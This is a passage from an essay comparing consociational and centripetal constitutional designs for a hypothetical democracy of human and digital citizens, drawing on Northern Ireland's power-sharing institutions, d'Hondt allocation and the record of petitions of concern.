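# Consociational and centripetal constitutions for a democracy of humans and digital minds

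## The divided polity and the two proposed remedies

Consociational power-sharing and centripetal design are the two best-known constitutional remedies for democracies whose citizens vote in hostile blocs. The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the consociational approach in the late 1960s. Under it, the leaders of all the blocs govern together, and each bloc has guarantees that the others cannot vote away. Donald Horowitz, a scholar of law and ethnic conflict, proposed the centripetal approach as a rival in the 1980s, with election rules that reward politicians for winning support outside their own bloc. Both men had religious, linguistic and ethnic divisions in mind. A division between human and artificial citizens would be a new case for either theory, and probably a harder one, since an artificial citizen might copy itself, merge with another or think many times faster than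 a human.

### Digital minds as citizens

A *digital mind* is an artificial system that may have moral or political standing of its own. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss two candidates: whole-brain emulations, which are computer-based systems that mirror the causal structure of a brain to some chosen level of detail, and highly capable successors to today's language models that can pursue their own goals. Emulating a human brain may take decades, if it ever happens. Bradley and Saad point out that simulations of a nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons, have just begun to work, and still imperfectly. The second route looks shorter. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports Derek Shiller's projection that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. He counts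 AI systems with traits like agency, personality and intelligence that may warrant moral consideration.

A *digital citizen* is a digital mind that holds political rights, including the vote. None exists, so the case is hypothetical, and many serious people reject its premise. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think current architectures are unlikely to host consciousness, and that even a conscious system of this kind would have the wrong sort of consciousness for a person. They add that the swarm-like character of frontier systems makes this problem worse.

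Political theorists mostly use one of two principles to decide whether an artificial system could belong to the *demos*, the people entitled to govern or to elect those who do. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. Taken literally, it is far too broad. Existing AI systems pursue goals, and laws that regulate their use affect how well they do so, but in that sense of "interest" a virus has interests too. The usual fix is to count only psychological interests, which belong to beings with some inner life. Whether AI should have a vote then depends on whether it is conscious, and the principle also includes children and many animals unless it requires voters to be able to take part in politics.

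The all-subjected principle includes in the demos everyone whom the law binds, but "binds" can be read in three ways. On a purely legal reading, the law binds anything it treats as a bearer of rights or duties, as New Zealand's law treats a river. A more demanding reading requires the capacity to understand a rule and comply with it. The most demanding reading requires the capacity to recognise the law's authority as legitimate, a moral judgement that an AI system might conceivably never make. The legal reading oddly lets a legislature settle who deserves the vote simply by declining to recognise someone as a legal person, since personhood would determine membership of the demos.

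A machine could also satisfy one of the two principles without the other, by suffering without being able to deliberate, or by reasoning well about the law without feeling anything. The discussion below assumes that digital citizens have experiences, understand the law and can obey it, and can judge whether it deserves obedience. These are large assumptions, but without them the dispute would be about who belongs in the electorate, which no constitutional design for sharing power could settle.

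### What the law now says

American states have been legislating in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws against AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article, from late June, lists Tennessee among the states with pending bills, but Tennessee had enacted its law in April. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records the act as Public Chapter 781 and summarizes it as excluding artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person". The law firm Orrick reads it as also excluding AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person".

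Legislators in other states have proposed similar laws. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard filed House Bill 3546, which would affirm that AI systems may not receive legal personhood under the state's constitution or laws (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards*, 2026). The House passed it by 94 to 2 in March. It seems to have stalled after that, because by June Maynard was talking of bringing back some of his AI ideas in new versions (High Plains Public Radio, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Missouri's bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law and bar them from marrying, according to the state House's summary (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*). Bills were also pending in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington in the summer, and a Kentucky representative, Adrielle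 Camuel, has asked for one for the 2027 session (LEX 18, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

As that last title suggests, most of these legislators are worried about blame. Maynard told SAN, for *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, that he wanted to act early so that companies could not "shift off any accidents onto the AI". Elections are a lesser concern. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists among its reasons candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office. A California bill in BillTrack50's database would exclude AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in laws including the state's open-meeting laws and its Political Reform Act.

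Current law does not come close to giving digital minds the vote. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution confers citizenship on persons born or naturalised in the United States, so a being that is not a person does not qualify. Personhood alone would not secure the vote either. American corporations have had Fourteenth Amendment protections since the *Santa Clara* case of 1886, but they cannot vote for Congress. Elsewhere there have been gestures towards legal status for machines. Saudi Arabia, which does not elect its national legislature, granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, and in 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for sophisticated machines.

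The state laws may be hard to undo. According to The Regulatory Review, none of the nine state measures it counts has an expiry date or provides for scientific review, although a survey of 582 AI researchers found a median estimate of 25 to 30 percent for the chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, has challenged Utah's statute as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still open in June. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called for a worldwide ban on AI personhood but predicts that at least some countries will probably grant it within five years.

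Few academic works discuss whether AI should get voting power once it has personhood. Lebrun, in *The Artificial Voter*, asks under which conditions it should, and weighs possible gains, such as better representation of future generations, against the loss of accountability and human self-rule. Lebrun is asking whom to admit to the electorate, whereas Lijphart and Horowitz took the electorate as given and asked how its parts could live together. Both built their theories on human societies, so applying these to digital citizens is extrapolation, and no more reliable than the assumptions behind it.

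### A polity in two camps

The *model polity* is a hypothetical state with 10 million human and 4 million digital citizens, counting only those who have the vote. Its parliament has 100 seats, divided among the parties in proportion to their shares of the vote. All the numbers are invented. Every citizen votes, and at first they all vote for a party of their own kind.

| Party | Seats at the start | Seats in the later state |
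|---|---|---|
| Human hard-liners | 40 | 11 |
| Human moderates | 31 | 9 |
| Digital moderates | 17 | 47 |
| Digital hard-liners | 12 | 33 |

In the later state, there are 40 million digital citizens and still 10 million humans, so humans have 20% of the vote. The right-hand column keeps the balance between moderates and hard-liners within each camp unchanged, which is a simplifying assumption rather than a forecast.

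A *cleavage* is a lasting social division that shapes how people vote and organise. A *segment* is one of the groups into which a divided society splits for political purposes. The model polity has one cleavage that matters and two segments. Most real democracies have several cleavages and function tolerably well when these cross-cut, meaning that opponents on one issue are allies on another. Swiss citizens speak different languages, but Stojanović (2019) observes in *Democracy, ethnoicracy and consociational demoicracy* that all the national parties in Switzerland are multilingual. Such a party cannot campaign for one language against another without losing some of its own voters. Cleavages reinforce each other when the same people are allies on every issue.

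A human-digital cleavage could easily be reinforcing. Humans eat, breathe and age, so they have views about farmland, air and pensions. Digital citizens would have views about the price of electricity, the ownership of data centres and whether anyone may switch off a running mind. On most of these questions, one can guess a citizen's side from whether the citizen is human or digital. But some interests and loyalties could cut across the divide. A digital accountant and a human accountant might want much the same from the tax code, and an emulation of a devout Catholic may well remain a devout Catholic. The model polity assumes the bad case, in which the other divisions have faded and politics has split into two camps.

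In that case ordinary majority rule no longer does what its defenders value. Losing an election is bearable when the losers can hope to win a later one. The digital parties have 29 seats and need 51, so they would have to win over about three in every ten human voters, and by assumption human voters do not cross over. Horowitz likened elections of this kind to a census, because the results show the size of each group. A human majority of 71 could then legally ration electricity to data centres year after year, and nothing the digital parties said in a campaign would change that.

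In the later state, the positions are reversed. Humans hold 20 seats, and the digital moderates are four seats short of governing alone. If a human majority had written simple majority rule into the constitution because it suited them, humans would now be subject to it as a minority. Both camps therefore have reason to fear the rule, though at different times. A far-sighted human politician might want to enact minority protections while humans still have the votes.

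The moderates of the two camps cannot govern together at the start, because they hold only 48 seats and need either a hard-line party or three defectors. The human moderates could form a majority of 60 with both digital parties, but this would expose them to *outbidding*, which is competition within a segment in which parties win votes by taking a harder line against the other segment. Suppose the human moderates offer a legal guarantee that nobody may delete a digital citizen in order to form the coalition. The human hard-liners call it a sell-out, and human voters who dislike the deal can switch to them. Digital voters who like it don't replace those lost votes, because they vote for digital parties. If 11 of the human moderates' 31 points move to the human hard-liners, the hard-liners hold 51 seats and govern alone. The human moderates can foresee this and may decide never to make the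 offer. Digital moderates face the same pressure from digital hard-liners.

### Two remedies

Some political scientists concluded from such dynamics that multi-ethnic democracies were doomed to instability; Stojanović cites Rabushka and Shepsle, writing in the early 1970s. Lijphart thought he had counterexamples. The Netherlands had for generations consisted of Calvinist, Catholic, socialist and liberal "pillars", each with its own schools, hospitals and newspapers. Such a divided country should have been ungovernable, but it was peaceful. Lijphart's "Consociational Democracy" (1969) attributed this to the pillars' leaders, who knew the danger and deliberately worked together to avert it. He considered their cooperation more important than any particular institution.

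By the time of *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he had nonetheless reduced the arrangement to four institutional tools. A *grand coalition* is a government that includes representatives of every main segment. In the model polity, digital ministers would sit in the cabinet even though the human parties could form one without them. A *mutual veto* lets each segment block decisions that affect its vital interests. Because every segment has a veto, one that blocks freely can expect to be blocked in return, which should keep the veto from paralysing the state. *Proportionality* allocates seats, posts and money by each segment's size, or by a fixed ratio that stands in for size. Digital citizens would at first get 29 of every 100 civil service jobs. *Segmental autonomy* lets each segment govern itself on matters that mainly concern its own members. Dutch Catholics ran Catholic schools, for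 example, and digital citizens might make their own rules about backups and the editing of memories.

Later writers distinguish two kinds of consociation. In a "corporate" one, Stojanović explains, the constitution names the segments before anyone votes. In a "liberal" one, people form whatever parties they like, and the election decides which parties share power. A corporate constitution for the model polity would name humans and digital minds, while a liberal one would refer only to parties, so a mixed party might one day win a share of power.

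In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), Horowitz objected to the grand coalition. Leaders who join one expose themselves to rivals in their own segment, and if there are no such rivals already, forming a coalition across the divide will create them. Lijphart expects leaders to be statesmanlike after the election, but they have just won it by appealing only to their own side and will have to win the next one the same way. Horowitz asked what reward they would get for compromising.

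His own answer was to build the reward into the election. Under *centripetal design*, politicians should need votes from outside their own segment to win. They get these votes through *vote pooling*, in which parties from different segments exchange votes, usually lower preferences. *A Democratic South Africa?* (1991) recommended the *alternative vote*, in which voters rank the candidates and the lowest drop out one by one until somebody has a majority. If the model polity elected a president this way, the human moderate would start with 31% against the hard-liner's 40% and need another 20 points. Digital voters, who hold the other 29%, could not reward human moderates in the earlier example, but here they can do so with their lower preferences. To earn those preferences, the human moderate must offer them something before polling day, and must deliver it to win their support again at the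 next election.

The dispute is largely about when the compromise happens and who makes it. Under Lijphart's approach, voters choose leaders from their own segment, and those leaders negotiate a compromise after the election. Horowitz wants voters on both sides of the divide to help choose who gets elected, so that much of the bargaining is over before the votes come in. Each approach depends on something a badly divided society may lack. Lijphart's needs leaders who want peace and followers who will let them make it. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, two of his best-known successors, list both among the key conditions. Horowitz's needs voters willing to give a lower preference to a party of the other camp, and moderates strong enough to survive the early rounds of the count.

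The two schemes also differ in what the minority gets. Under Lijphart's, digital citizens have their own ministers and a veto. Under Horowitz's, they may get a human president who needed their votes to win. Consociationalists consider influence over which member of the majority rules a poor substitute for a share in ruling. A centripetalist can answer that a guaranteed share gives human politicians no reason to care what digital voters think, and that digital politicians have an incentive to keep the division alive because their jobs depend on it.

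The evidence from Lijphart's original cases is weaker than their fame suggests. Brian Barry, an early critic, doubted that the Dutch had ever been divided as Northern Ireland was. Rinus van Schendelen argued that the Netherlands had seen few riots before its leaders started sharing power, and that those leaders mostly wanted office. If they were right, power-sharing did not cause the calm credited to it. McGarry and O'Leary base their defence of power-sharing more on recent wars, where they think such settlements have often been the most practical way to stop the fighting.

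Stojanović doubts that consociations are stable. Some become ordinary liberal democracies as a common identity grows. In Austria, one of Lijphart's first examples, the share of citizens who thought of Austrians as a distinct nation rose from 47% in 1966 to 80% in 1993, and power-sharing declined. Others become what he calls "ethnoicracy", in which the main ethnic groups divide power among themselves and marginalize everyone else. He puts Belgium, Bosnia, Lebanon and Northern Ireland in this group. He suggests combining the two models by adding centripetal devices to a consociation, so that a thin common citizenry can form across the segments.

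Lijphart called consociationalism a "passing phase" in the four countries he began with. Revisiting them in 2002, he judged that it was fading in Austria and the Netherlands and persisting in Belgium and Switzerland, though Stojanović disputes the Swiss case. Lijphart proposed that ethnic and linguistic cleavages need consociationalism for longer than religious and ideological ones do. A digital citizen cannot stop being digital the way a Dutch Catholic could stop going to Mass, and a human could become digital only through emulation, which nobody can yet perform on a human brain. If Lijphart's pattern holds, the model polity would need its guarantees for a very long time, and its politicians could build careers on the division throughout.

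## Shared government and mutual vetoes: Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland has had a compulsory grand coalition and a mutual veto since 1999, with long interruptions, so it shows how politicians behave under such guarantees over a generation. Most of its Protestants are unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and most of its Catholics are nationalists, who want to join the Republic of Ireland. Between 1921 and 1972 the region had its own parliament. The Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) won every election to it, so nationalists, though they could vote, were out of government for half a century. The British government then ruled the region directly. Moderates from both sides formed a power-sharing executive in January 1974, but a strike by loyalists, the militant wing of unionism, brought it down in May. The Belfast Agreement of April 1998, usually called the Good Friday Agreement,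 provided for power-sharing again, this time with places in government for hard-liners as well.

### How the institutions work

The agreement, in The Irish Times' *Full text of the agreement (5)*, provides for an Assembly of 108 members, which fell to 90 in 2017. At their first meeting, members register as nationalist, unionist or other. Those who choose "other", such as Alliance Party members, count towards the overall total in a vote but towards neither bloc.

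A First Minister and a deputy First Minister jointly head the cabinet, known as the Executive. They have equal powers despite their titles, and if one resigns, the other loses office too. Under the 1998 rules, the Assembly elected them as a pair, which required a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. The St Andrews Agreement of 2006 abolished that vote. The largest party now nominates the First Minister, and the largest party of the other bloc nominates the deputy. Unionists no longer have to vote for a nationalist, but either party can stop a government from forming by declining to nominate.

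Parties fill most of the other ministries by the *d'Hondt rule*, which the Belgian mathematician Victor d'Hondt devised in the 1880s. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Understanding the D'Hondt Method* gives the formula as S / (1 + M), where S is a party's number of seats and M the number of ministries it already holds. The party with the highest figure picks any available ministry, which lowers its figure, and the party that then has the highest figure picks next. Nobody negotiates a coalition or votes on the result. If a party refuses its turn, the next party in line gets the post, so a party that boycotts the Executive by refusing ministries leaves them to its rivals. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had opposed the agreement, took its two ministries in 1999 but stayed away from Executive meetings. The Assembly elects the justice minister separately, by a cross-community vote,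 although since 2014 the post has counted towards the winning party's M.

Most bills need only a simple majority. Budgets, the Assembly's standing orders and some other decisions need cross-community support, which a measure can show by passing either of two tests. *Parallel consent* requires a majority of all members voting, including a majority of the unionists and a majority of the nationalists. A *weighted majority* requires 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of each bloc.

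Thirty members can bring any other decision under these tests by signing a *petition of concern*. Since the St Andrews Agreement, any three ministers have also been able to insist on a cross-community vote in the Executive, which creates a further veto. This veto can stop a government bill before it reaches the Assembly, because the Executive must approve the bill first.

### Ten ministries and 29 votes

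Suppose the model polity copies these rules, with humans and digital citizens as the two blocs and ten ministries to allot. The parties would choose in this order, with each party's figure at the time in brackets.

| Choice | At the start | In the later state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human hard-liners (40) | Digital moderates (47) |
| 2 | Human moderates (31) | Digital hard-liners (33) |
| 3 | Human hard-liners (20) | Digital moderates (23.5) |
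| 4 | Digital moderates (17) | Digital hard-liners (16.5) |
| 5 | Human moderates (15.5) | Digital moderates (15.7) |
| 6 | Human hard-liners (13.3) | Digital moderates (11.75) |
| 7 | Digital hard-liners (12) | Human hard-liners (11) |
| 8 | Human moderates (10.3) | Digital hard-liners (11) |
| 9 | Human hard-liners (10) | Digital moderates (9.4) |
| 10 | Digital moderates (8.5) | Human moderates (9) |

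At the start, the human hard-liners get four ministries, the human moderates three, the digital moderates two and the digital hard-liners one. Digital citizens have 29% of the seats and get three of the ten ministries, a roughly proportional share, but no digital party picks until the fourth turn. If human parties have taken finance, energy and justice by then, the digital parties will have to choose from the other seven.

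Humans hold two ministries in the later state, and the second is precarious. The human moderates win the tenth choice with a figure of 9, against 8.25 for the digital hard-liners. If a single seat moved from the human moderates to the human hard-liners, that ministry would go to the digital side, even with the same number of human voters. The tie at 11 affects only who chooses first. Northern Ireland breaks ties by rerunning the formula with first-preference votes, which would not help here because seats in the model polity match votes exactly. The veto also requires three ministers, so the two human ministers could not use it in the later state, when humans would most need it, although the three digital ministers could use it at the start.

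The Assembly vetoes are less affected by changes in the blocs' sizes. Parallel consent requires a majority of each bloc, so 15 of the 29 digital members can block a measure that the other 85 members support. In the later state, ten of the 20 human members could block a measure even if the other ten and all 80 digital members supported it. The digital moderates, with 17 seats, can block a measure alone, and so can the human hard-liners, with 40 seats at the start and 11 later.

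A weighted majority makes it harder for the digital side to block a measure that all the human members support. Blocking it takes 18 digital votes, since 12 votes in favour would already be 40% of the bloc. The weighted majority also makes it easier for moderates to pass a compromise, such as the guarantee against deletion that the human moderates were afraid to offer. They and both digital parties have exactly 60 votes between them, and the moderates are 44% of the human members, so the guarantee passes. It would fail under parallel consent, where it needs 36 human votes and has 31. Because Northern Ireland accepts either test for most purposes, the human hard-liners would have to win over just one moderate to stop this deal there.

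The petition's threshold would also be safer as a share of the segment than as a share of the whole chamber, because a small segment may otherwise be unable to invoke a veto that the constitution gives it. Northern Ireland's petition requires thirty signatures, which were 28% of the original Assembly and are a third of the present one. With the same threshold in a chamber of 100, the 29 digital members would be one signature short.

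### Peace and collapse

About 3,500 people died in the conflict known as the Troubles between the late 1960s and 1998, nearly 500 of them in 1972. Four months after the agreement, a bomb planted by dissident republicans killed 29 people in Omagh. Since the mid-2000s the police have recorded fewer than ten security-related deaths a year.

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) and the main loyalist groups first declared ceasefires in 1994, five years before the Executive took office, and large-scale killing did not return in the years when there was no Executive. This suggests that the peace did not depend from day to day on ministers governing together. The settlement as a whole may still have helped to keep the peace, as it also released prisoners, led to police reform and gave republicans a route into government.

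The Executive has been out of action for about ten of the 27 years since it first met.

| Period | Immediate cause |
|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | London suspended the institutions over the IRA's failure to disarm |
| August and September 2001 | London suspended them for a day each time, to gain time after the First Minister resigned |
| October 2002 to May 2007 | London suspended them after allegations of an IRA spy ring in the government's offices |
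| January 2017 to January 2020 | The deputy First Minister resigned over a badly run subsidy for renewable heating |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | The First Minister resigned over post-Brexit checks on goods from Great Britain |

Sinn Féin, the republican party long linked to the IRA, used the joint office to bring down the government in 2017, and the DUP did the same in 2022, the two latest collapses. After the election of 2 March 2017, Parliament in London passed the *Northern Ireland (Ministerial Appointments and Regional Rates) Act 2017* to give the parties more time to appoint ministers, and they took almost three more years. In 2022 Parliament amended the *Northern Ireland Act 1998* so that ministers can stay in their departments as caretakers for up to 24 weeks after a new Assembly first meets, or 48 weeks after the two top posts fall vacant, after which they must leave office.

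During these gaps, civil servants ran the departments, and the UK Parliament passed budgets and some laws. The model polity has no higher government to step in, so if its own government collapsed for three years, someone would have to decide who could lawfully pay the electricity bill.

### What the petitions blocked

At first members seldom used the petition of concern. Ray McCaffrey, an Assembly researcher, counted 56 petitions up to March 2013, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Official Report (Hansard)* (2013). The Assembly's *additional info on petitions of concern* lists 33 of these in the 2007–11 term and 16 in the first two years of the next. Use then rose sharply. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* gives a total of 115 for the whole 2011–16 term, which would mean about 99 in its last three years. The DUP, the only party with 30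 members of its own, signed 86 petitions, 82 of them with no other party. Sinn Féin and the moderate nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) signed 29 each.

The total overstates how quarrelsome the parties were. Members could file a separate petition against each amendment, so the 115 petitions concerned only 31 bills and motions. In 2015 members filed 60, largely over a single welfare bill. The DUP petitioned against 47 amendments to that bill, and Sinn Féin and the SDLP then petitioned against the bill itself.

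The subjects of the petitions are more damning. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, and a DUP petition blocked it. The Assembly's standards commissioner complained that five members had been found guilty of misconduct during his tenure, and that petitions had saved three of them from any sanction. In *Petition of concern*, the UUP's chief whip, Robin Swann, told The Detail that petitions were "bandied about like confetti". Neither welfare rates nor a member's conduct in committee seems to threaten one community's survival.

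Alex Schwartz, a law lecturer at Queen's University Belfast, thought the frequency of the veto's use mattered less than the kind of use. He offered an Assembly committee three ways to narrow it: confine it to listed subjects such as flags, culture and the legacy of the conflict; tie it to human rights and equality; or let the courts or the Speaker review each petition. The committee agreed on none of them. Schwartz also argued that the veto had not paralysed the Assembly, which had passed 86 laws in the seven years or so after 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. The comparison is useful, but a count of laws passed cannot include any that politicians never introduced because they expected a veto.

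When the parties restored the Executive in 2020, they promised to petition only in the most exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, according to the UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. Parliament wrote the reforms into law in 2022, adding a 14-day period for considering each petition and ending petitions against motions without legal or procedural effect. But the Assembly did not update its rules, and in January 2026 it allowed a petition against a non-binding motion on observer status in the European Union, a decision criticized in the SDLP's *Petition of concern confusion exposes Stormont farce* (2026). The Assembly was only preparing to vote on new rules that November. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* describes four draft standing orders, two of which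 would stop members from filing successive petitions to extend the 14-day delay. Adopting them requires cross-community support, so unionists or nationalists could block changes to the petition rules.

Meanwhile the DUP was petitioning against a Sinn Féin bill that would have required the Department of Education to plan the supply of teachers and other staff for Irish-language schools. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports both sides' arguments. The bill's sponsor, Pat Sheehan, called the petition a disgraceful abuse of a protection for minorities. David Brooks of the DUP replied that his party had used a lawful mechanism and was not punishing anyone. The UUP's leader, Jon Burrows, whose party had also signed, said the bill was costly and duplicated work already under way. When the Assembly voted on 24 November, 43 of the 73 members present backed the bill, but it fell,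 according to the Irish-language report *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* from Tuairisc.ie. One more vote would have taken it past the required 60%, but it would still have needed the support of 40% of unionists.

In this episode, the wish to retaliate was a reason to use the veto, whereas Lijphart argued that fear of being blocked in return would make a bloc use its veto sparingly. The DUP's leader, Gavin Robinson, linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in an unrelated dispute over a Protestant parade at Drumcree.

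### The hard-liners take office

Horowitz predicted that leaders who joined a grand coalition would lose votes to rivals on their own side. At first sight, Northern Ireland supports this prediction. The UUP and the SDLP led their blocs in 1998, and both had lost the lead by 2003.

| Party | 1998 | 2003 | 2007 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUP (moderate unionist) | 28 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| DUP (hard-line unionist) | 20 | 30 | 36 | 25 |
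| SDLP (moderate nationalist) | 24 | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| Sinn Féin (hard-line nationalist) | 18 | 24 | 28 | 27 |

The figures are Assembly seats, out of 108 in the first three elections and 90 in 2022.

But the DUP and Sinn Féin moderated as they gained support. The IRA gave up its weapons in 2005, and Sinn Féin endorsed the police in January 2007. That May the DUP's founder, Ian Paisley, who had spent his career denouncing power-sharing, became First Minister alongside Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander. O'Leary and two co-authors later described the DUP and Sinn Féin as "tribune" parties. They argued that voters wanted the toughest available negotiator to represent them inside the shared government, but did not necessarily want that government to fail. Pure outbidding would have produced parties that refused to share power at all.

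Both readings are partly true. The institutions brought hard-liners into government, which the 1974 executive had not done. They also rewarded the largest party in each bloc, particularly after 2006, when that party gained an automatic claim to one of the two top jobs. In the later state of the model polity, the human hard-liners would nominate the deputy First Minister because they have 11 seats to the moderates' nine. Human voters who wanted a strong voice in the joint office would have good reason to back the larger party.

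Outbidding has also continued. In a November 2026 LucidTalk poll reported by Slugger O'Toole, Traditional Unionist Voice (TUV), which is harder-line than the DUP, drew level with it at 14%, although the more moderate UUP had 15%. Sinn Féin was at 28%, after the largest jump LucidTalk had ever recorded for one party. Every nationalist leader had gained from the Drumcree dispute and every unionist leader had lost ground, while support for the Executive had fallen to 29%.

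### Is it deadlock?

Critics could point to several events in the autumn of 2026. The Executive had not agreed a budget for a financial year that was more than half over, and the Northern Ireland Secretary, Chris Bryant, was warning that he might have to set one himself (Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026)). A workers' rights bill failed without reaching the Assembly because the Executive did not approve it (Arthur Cox's *Northern Ireland’s Good Jobs Bill* (2026)). The DUP, UUP and TUV backed a motion of no confidence in the First Minister, Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill (The Irish Times' *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O’Neill* (2026)). They could not remove her on their own because the agreement requires a cross-community vote to remove a minister. The DUP did bar her from an economic summit with the Prime Minister (Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly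 Bulletin 31/10/26* (2026)).

The Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland’s “government in name only” is failing to deliver* observes that the dominant parties do not seem to suffer for poor results. This is to be expected when each competes mainly within its own bloc and the rules give all the large parties a place in government. A voter angry about hospital waiting lists can switch parties, but not easily to one that will replace the government. Money from London may further weaken the parties' incentive to improve results. Robert Chote, chair of the Fiscal Council, warned MPs in July that repeated bailouts without conditions would teach politicians at Stormont, the seat of the Assembly, that the Treasury always gives way (Slugger O'Toole's *Chambré Weekly Bulletin 20/07/2026* (2026)).

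McGarry and O'Leary defend the settlement against this kind of criticism. They argue that the early crises had more to do with disarmament, policing and the British government's use of its power to suspend the institutions than with power-sharing as such. They admire the d'Hondt rule because it allocates ministries without requiring enemies to negotiate, and because it discourages parties from walking out, since rivals could take their ministries. They also compare the settlement with a voluntary coalition of moderates, which would have left out Sinn Féin and the DUP, the parties best placed to wreck it. A slow government that includes both parties may be better than a coalition that excludes them.

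Their first point was stronger for the early suspensions than it is now. The IRA disarmed long ago, and local parties used the joint office to bring down the Executive in 2017 and 2022. But the bitterness of 2026 did not produce another collapse. The Irish Times' *Stormont staggers on, but this is a dangerous moment for Northern Ireland* (2026) found little appetite in September for bringing power-sharing down, and a month later Robinson resisted calls from within the DUP to do so. Also, not every measure needs the support of both blocs. On 10 November the Assembly voted 49 to 24 to pass a Sinn Féin bill on meal payments for poorer children in the school holidays, although the DUP education minister called it fiscally reckless.

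By July 2026, all of the five main parties but the DUP had proposed reforms. Sinn Féin wants to stop any one party from blocking the formation of an Executive or the choice of a Speaker (4ni's *Sinn Féin To Press Stormont Reforms In Talks* (2026)). 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026) describes a more detailed plan. If a party refused to nominate a First Minister or deputy First Minister, the right would pass to the next eligible party. The plan would also remove the extra vetoes from the St Andrews Agreement and might later allow voluntary coalitions. Hilary Benn, Northern Ireland Secretary until Bryant replaced him, doubted that the rules were the whole problem and told MPs that "you cannot legislate to change a political culture".

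He may be right about culture, but the SDLP's rule would change what a walkout achieves. In the model polity, if the right to nominate passed to another party of the same segment, the digital hard-liners could nominate a deputy First Minister when the digital moderates refused. Bringing down the government would then require both digital parties or both human parties to walk out. A party thinking of leaving would know that its closest competitor might take its place, which would deter it more than an appeal to its conscience. The rule offers less protection where only one party represents a segment.

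### Existing law and new digital rights

Northern Ireland's vetoes are formally the same for both communities, but their effects depend on existing law, since a veto can stop a new law but cannot create one. This matters more in the model polity, where humans would have written most of the law before any digital citizen could vote. No country has tried such a system, so the analysis below reasons from the model's assumptions.

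Suppose that the law on the day of admission lets the owner of a data centre delete a running mind whose bills go unpaid. The digital parties and the human moderates want to repeal it, but under parallel consent the human hard-liners can block the repeal, so deletion remains legal. Suppose instead that the law already forbids deletion and both human parties want to allow it. Fifteen digital members can block the change, so deletion remains illegal. The voting rule is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on which law was already in force.

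Same-sex couples in Northern Ireland were in the same position as the digital citizens in the first case. A majority of the Assembly had come to support same-sex marriage, but the law did not change. Couples could marry from 2020 only because Parliament in London changed the law while the Assembly was not sitting. Digital citizens with no outside legislature to turn to might wait indefinitely for a similar change.

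The veto would be most valuable to humans later, when digital minds are the majority. Laws already protect clean air, farmland and safe drinking water, and a digital majority might see those laws as a needless expense. Ten human votes could preserve every one of them. Unionists' position has changed in a similar way. They accepted the vetoes when they were the majority, and *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (Emerson, June 2026) describes how three unionist parties blocked a plan to raise the age of criminal responsibility. A digital politician helping to draft the constitution today could expect the same veto to lock in whatever humans had already decided.

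Digital citizens would also suffer more than humans when vetoes block new laws, because their circumstances would change faster. Humans have had centuries to write their basic protections into law, but minds that can be copied or paused would keep facing questions that no statute answers, such as who owns a backup. On each of these questions, the side that preferred to have no law would get its way by default.

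One remedy is to agree on a charter of basic digital rights before the vetoes take effect. However, digital citizens would then be asking for the charter when they had the least power to insist on it. They could refuse to endorse the constitution without it, but that threat only works if humans want their endorsement.

Another option is to limit the veto to attempts to take rights away and let an ordinary majority add new ones. But a new right for one side often imposes a burden on the other. If nobody may delete a mind for non-payment, someone else has to pay for its electricity, and human taxpayers would say that the measure takes something away from them.

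Schwartz's idea of confining the veto to listed subjects has a similar problem. In Northern Ireland, the list can at least begin with flags and language. But a digital citizen has to pay for electricity to stay alive, and rules about chips or cooling water may affect its health. If electricity prices and these rules all count as vital interests, the digital veto covers most of economic policy, while excluding them all would leave out the things most likely to hurt digital citizens. A court could decide case by case, but then the argument would be about whether the judges are human.

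### Waiting at different speeds

Unionists and nationalists experience delays at the same pace, but digital minds might run much faster than human ones. If every digital citizen experienced time a thousand times as fast as a human, one calendar day would feel to them like 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. The delays built into Northern Ireland's system would then feel much longer to digital citizens than to human ones.

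| Delay | For a human | For a digital citizen at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| A night's sleep for a minister | 8 hours | 11 months |
| Considering a petition of concern | 14 days | 38 years |
| Caretaker ministers after a new Assembly meets | 24 weeks | 460 years |
| The collapse of 2017 to 2020 | 3 years | 3,000 years |

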